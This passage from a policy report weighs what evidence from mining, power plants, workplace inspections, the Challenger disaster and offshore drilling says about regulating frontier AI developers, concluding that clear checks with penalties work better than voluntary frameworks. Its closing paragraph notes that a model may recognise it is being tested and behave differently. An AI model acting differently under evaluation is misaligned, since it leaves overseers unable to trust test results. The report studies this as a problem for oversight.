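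The report also warns that rules of this kind will probably disappoint if the regulator can't audit and inspect companies, or if companies can't manage their own risks well.

### Disclosure that outsiders can use

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so researchers could study what happened when companies reported them directly to investors.

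Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with other mines and linked the new disclosures to a fall of about 11% in both injuries and citations for safety violations. In a version of the study covering 151 owners, the fall in injuries was 13%, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Productivity also seems to have fallen, which suggests that the companies gave up some productivity for safety. Other differences between the two groups of mines could explain part of the result.

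Power plants responded similarly when they had to report their greenhouse gas emissions. They reduced their emission rates by about 7%, and plants owned by S&P 500 companies reduced theirs by 14%, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024). The paper gives shareholder pressure as one reason for the difference. But a plant with a lower emission rate can still emit more in total if it produces more electricity.

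In both cases companies disclosed figures that investors could compare, and in the mining case government inspectors had issued the citations. Under frontier AI laws, developers mostly describe their practices in their own words, and individual incident reports stay confidential. The mining result therefore supports publishing comparable incident rates more than publishing frameworks.

### Inspections and penalties

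Inspections are a better test of whether regulation reduces accidents than most safety rules are, because regulators sometimes choose workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries ran from about 2% to 18%, so the effect could have been very small.

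The study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its sample and had to build the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* therefore rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

The same team later studied a true lottery for inspections among 13,251 of the country's most dangerous workplaces. In the prespecified analysis, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, just short of statistical significance (Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*). This probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors missed a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others within three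 years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better targeting its inspections.

Safety inspections seem to reduce injuries mainly when they lead to penalties. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, a study of 6,842 large factories between 1979 and 1985, found that injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but not after inspections without one. Inspectors may penalise factories where safety is easiest to improve, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. But a wider research review, which ISHN's *Study* (2015) describes, also found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries, and only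 limited to mixed evidence that the threat of inspection alone does.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that between 1992 and 1998, inspections with penalties prevented injuries at smaller manufacturing workplaces but not at those with more than 250 workers. Large companies may already have had safety staff, or the fines may have been too small to matter to them. Frontier developers are also large, and a $1 million fine under SB 53 would cost them very little.

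### How rules weaken in practice

Organisations learn from experience, but they can also get used to danger, a process often called drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they investigated, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it look more normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working, but they couldn't prove it, and managers went ahead with the launch.

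Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and thought they were acting responsibly, but they gradually changed their idea of what was acceptable, in steps that didn't look reckless individually. The safe flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last returned safely.

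Outsiders can find it hard to tell drift from learning, because in both cases an organisation relaxes a rule and cites experience. It has learned something if it relaxes the rule because tests have shown how large the safety margin is, but it may be drifting if its only reason is that nothing has gone wrong so far.

OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a test continue after an alert looks more like drift, although the episode lasted weeks and NASA had years to get used to damaged seals. Drift is also a reason to compare each new version of a framework with the first version as well as the previous one. Anthropic could defend most of its revisions individually, but together they removed the promise to pause.

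Fear of reprisals can make drift worse by keeping workers from reporting warning signs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, 46% of surveyed crew members at Transocean, the rig's owner, felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### Which features went with less harm

| Kind of rule | Measured change | Closest rule for frontier AI |
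|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code without sanctions | Pollution no better, or 16% higher; perhaps 30–69% fewer serious accidents, at least at first | Company frameworks |
| Outside certification of management practices | None detectable | Illinois audit |
| Peer inspection backed by a regulator | Lower accident risk, according to a case study | Embedded evaluators, but without the regulator |
| Legal duty to write a plan | Larger falls in toxic releases | SB 53 |
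| Disclosure of comparable figures | 11–13% fewer mine injuries; 7% lower emission rates | Published test results, where they are comparable |
| Government inspection | 3–9% fewer injuries | EU AI Office's power to evaluate models |
| Inspection with a penalty | 22% fewer injuries, but no effect at large workplaces in a later period | EU AI Office's power to fine |

These figures come from different industries and count different harms, so they don't show how much better one kind of rule is than another. The pattern still fits what Andrew King concluded from research on self-regulation in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which is that effective programmes need clear, impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaign groups or from the threat of government regulation.

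The certification results suggest that impartial checks alone are not enough. It probably also matters whether the checker looks at actual harm and whether a bad result has consequences for the company. By this standard, most of what developers and legislators have produced since 2023 is of the less effective kinds, although the European code and the proposals in Congress come closer to the more effective ones.

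### How far the comparison holds for AI

Researchers could measure these effects only because harm was common. The accident study used 23,780 plant-years of data, where a plant-year is one plant observed for one year. The twelve companies with frontier frameworks would need almost 2,000 years to produce as many company-years. Even that sample was too small for the estimated reduction in fatal accidents to be statistically significant.

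Fewer minor accidents don't necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster either. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, many observers thought the US rules for offshore drilling were working well, and weeks earlier President Obama had said that technology had made drilling significantly safer. Meanwhile, companies had moved into deeper water and more difficult reservoirs. According to the National Academies report, the weaknesses of the old rules had not yet shown up in the accident data. AI developers are also moving into more dangerous work, and faster than the drilling companies did.

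The measured benefits look small compared with the speed of change in AI. If exposure to misaligned AI tripled every year, a one-time 9% reduction in the failure rate would offset about one month of growth, and a 22% reduction would offset less than three months. Even the optimistic 69% figure for Responsible Care would offset only about 13 months. By contrast, a factory can keep a 9% safety gain for years because its machines change little.

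AI is easier to study than other hazardous industries in some ways. Developers can record everything a model does and run the same scenario thousands of times, which no mine owner can do with a tunnel collapse. They could therefore count near misses even if catastrophes never happen. The National Academies report recommends collecting such data in high-hazard industries, but cautions that near misses may not track the risk of major disasters closely enough to serve as a legal standard. Unlike physical equipment, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which could make the counts less reliable.
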